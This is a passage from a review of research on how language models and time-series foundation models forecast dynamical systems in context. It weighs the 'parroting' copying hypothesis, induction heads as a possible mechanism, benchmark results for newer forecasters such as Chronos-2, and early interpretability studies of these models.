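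Parroting might also explain why LLaMA-2's error falls as a power of the context length. A longer context contains closer matches. If the system's attractor has dimension d, the distance to the closest match shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the context length. For example, four times as much context halves the distance on a two-dimensional attractor. Zhang and Gilpin found that the error of the next prediction shrinks at the same rate. They confirmed this relation for the parroting algorithm across many systems, but did not check whether LLaMA-2's error depends on the attractor's dimension in the same way. Their explanation also does not cover strongly random systems, such as Markov chains.

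A decaying oscillation would separate copying from regression more directly. Take the sequence 8, 0, −4, 0, 2, 0, in which each value is −0.5 times the one two steps earlier. A linear fit on the last two values correctly predicts −1. Parroting can only return values already in the context, so it cannot produce −1. It has no way to rescale what it copies, which is also why the induction head cannot continue a spring's motion from its first three states.

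Copying has a related weakness on chaotic systems. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) objects that parroting can produce only repeating cycles, while a chaotic system never repeats exactly and keeps amplifying small differences. The alternative it proposes can choose new neighbors at every step. Zhang and Gilpin answer this kind of objection by arguing that a long copied stretch has nearly the same measurable properties as the real system. This is true until the copy starts to repeat, so the disagreement matters mainly for forecasts longer than the context.

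### Induction heads as a possible mechanism

An induction head copies what followed an earlier match. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several of these heads together could produce parroting, which matches several values at once. If so, a circuit that developed for copying text could also continue numerical sequences, which would explain why language models can forecast without being trained to.

This is an argument by analogy, and they did not look for the heads in Chronos or a language model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, ablation experiments show that small attention-only models need induction heads for in-context learning, but the mechanism in larger models is more complex. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary language models with 1.7 billion parameters, using a repeated random sequence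 of 128 tokens. These models copied less accurately when the original was further back. The parroting algorithm has no such limit, so a model that relied on these heads might miss the best match in a long trajectory.

A head that matches only identical tokens can handle repeated words, but it would treat the nearby values 3.99 and 4.00 as unrelated because they share no digit at any position. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a "dispersive induction head", which would also raise the probability of similar tokens, but less so as the context grows. They inferred it from the shape of the fitted kernels and have not identified it in any model's activations.

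### Newer models

The two studies of language models used models from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat of either on the leading models of 2026. *Noise Titration* (2026) tested more recent forecasters, including Chronos-2 (2025), which was generally the strongest pretrained forecaster in the benchmark. On chaotic systems, all the pretrained forecasters had errors 10 to 100 times larger than FERN (2026), the benchmark's own trained model. The gap was much smaller on systems that were not chaotic. The paper calls this pattern consistent with parroting, since a smooth or periodic past is a better guide to the future. But many of the chaotic forecasts drifted to uninformative values. Those failures point to something other than copying, because a copied forecast would have kept reproducing the swings in the context.

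The design of Chronos-2 is another reason not to assume that it works like Chronos. As *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes, Chronos-2 divides the series into patches of several consecutive values, while the original Chronos reads one value per token. If the best match begins in the middle of a patch, copying whole patches would shift the forecast in time.

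Some researchers have begun to look inside pretrained models. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, to Chronos. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) studied Qwen3-14B as it forecast the motion of three masses joined by springs. It found features that track energy, and the correlation became stronger as the context grew, but it did not identify an algorithm. In successful forecasts, gradients suggested that the activations most correlated with energy also contributed more to the predicted digits, but the study did not test this by changing those activations.
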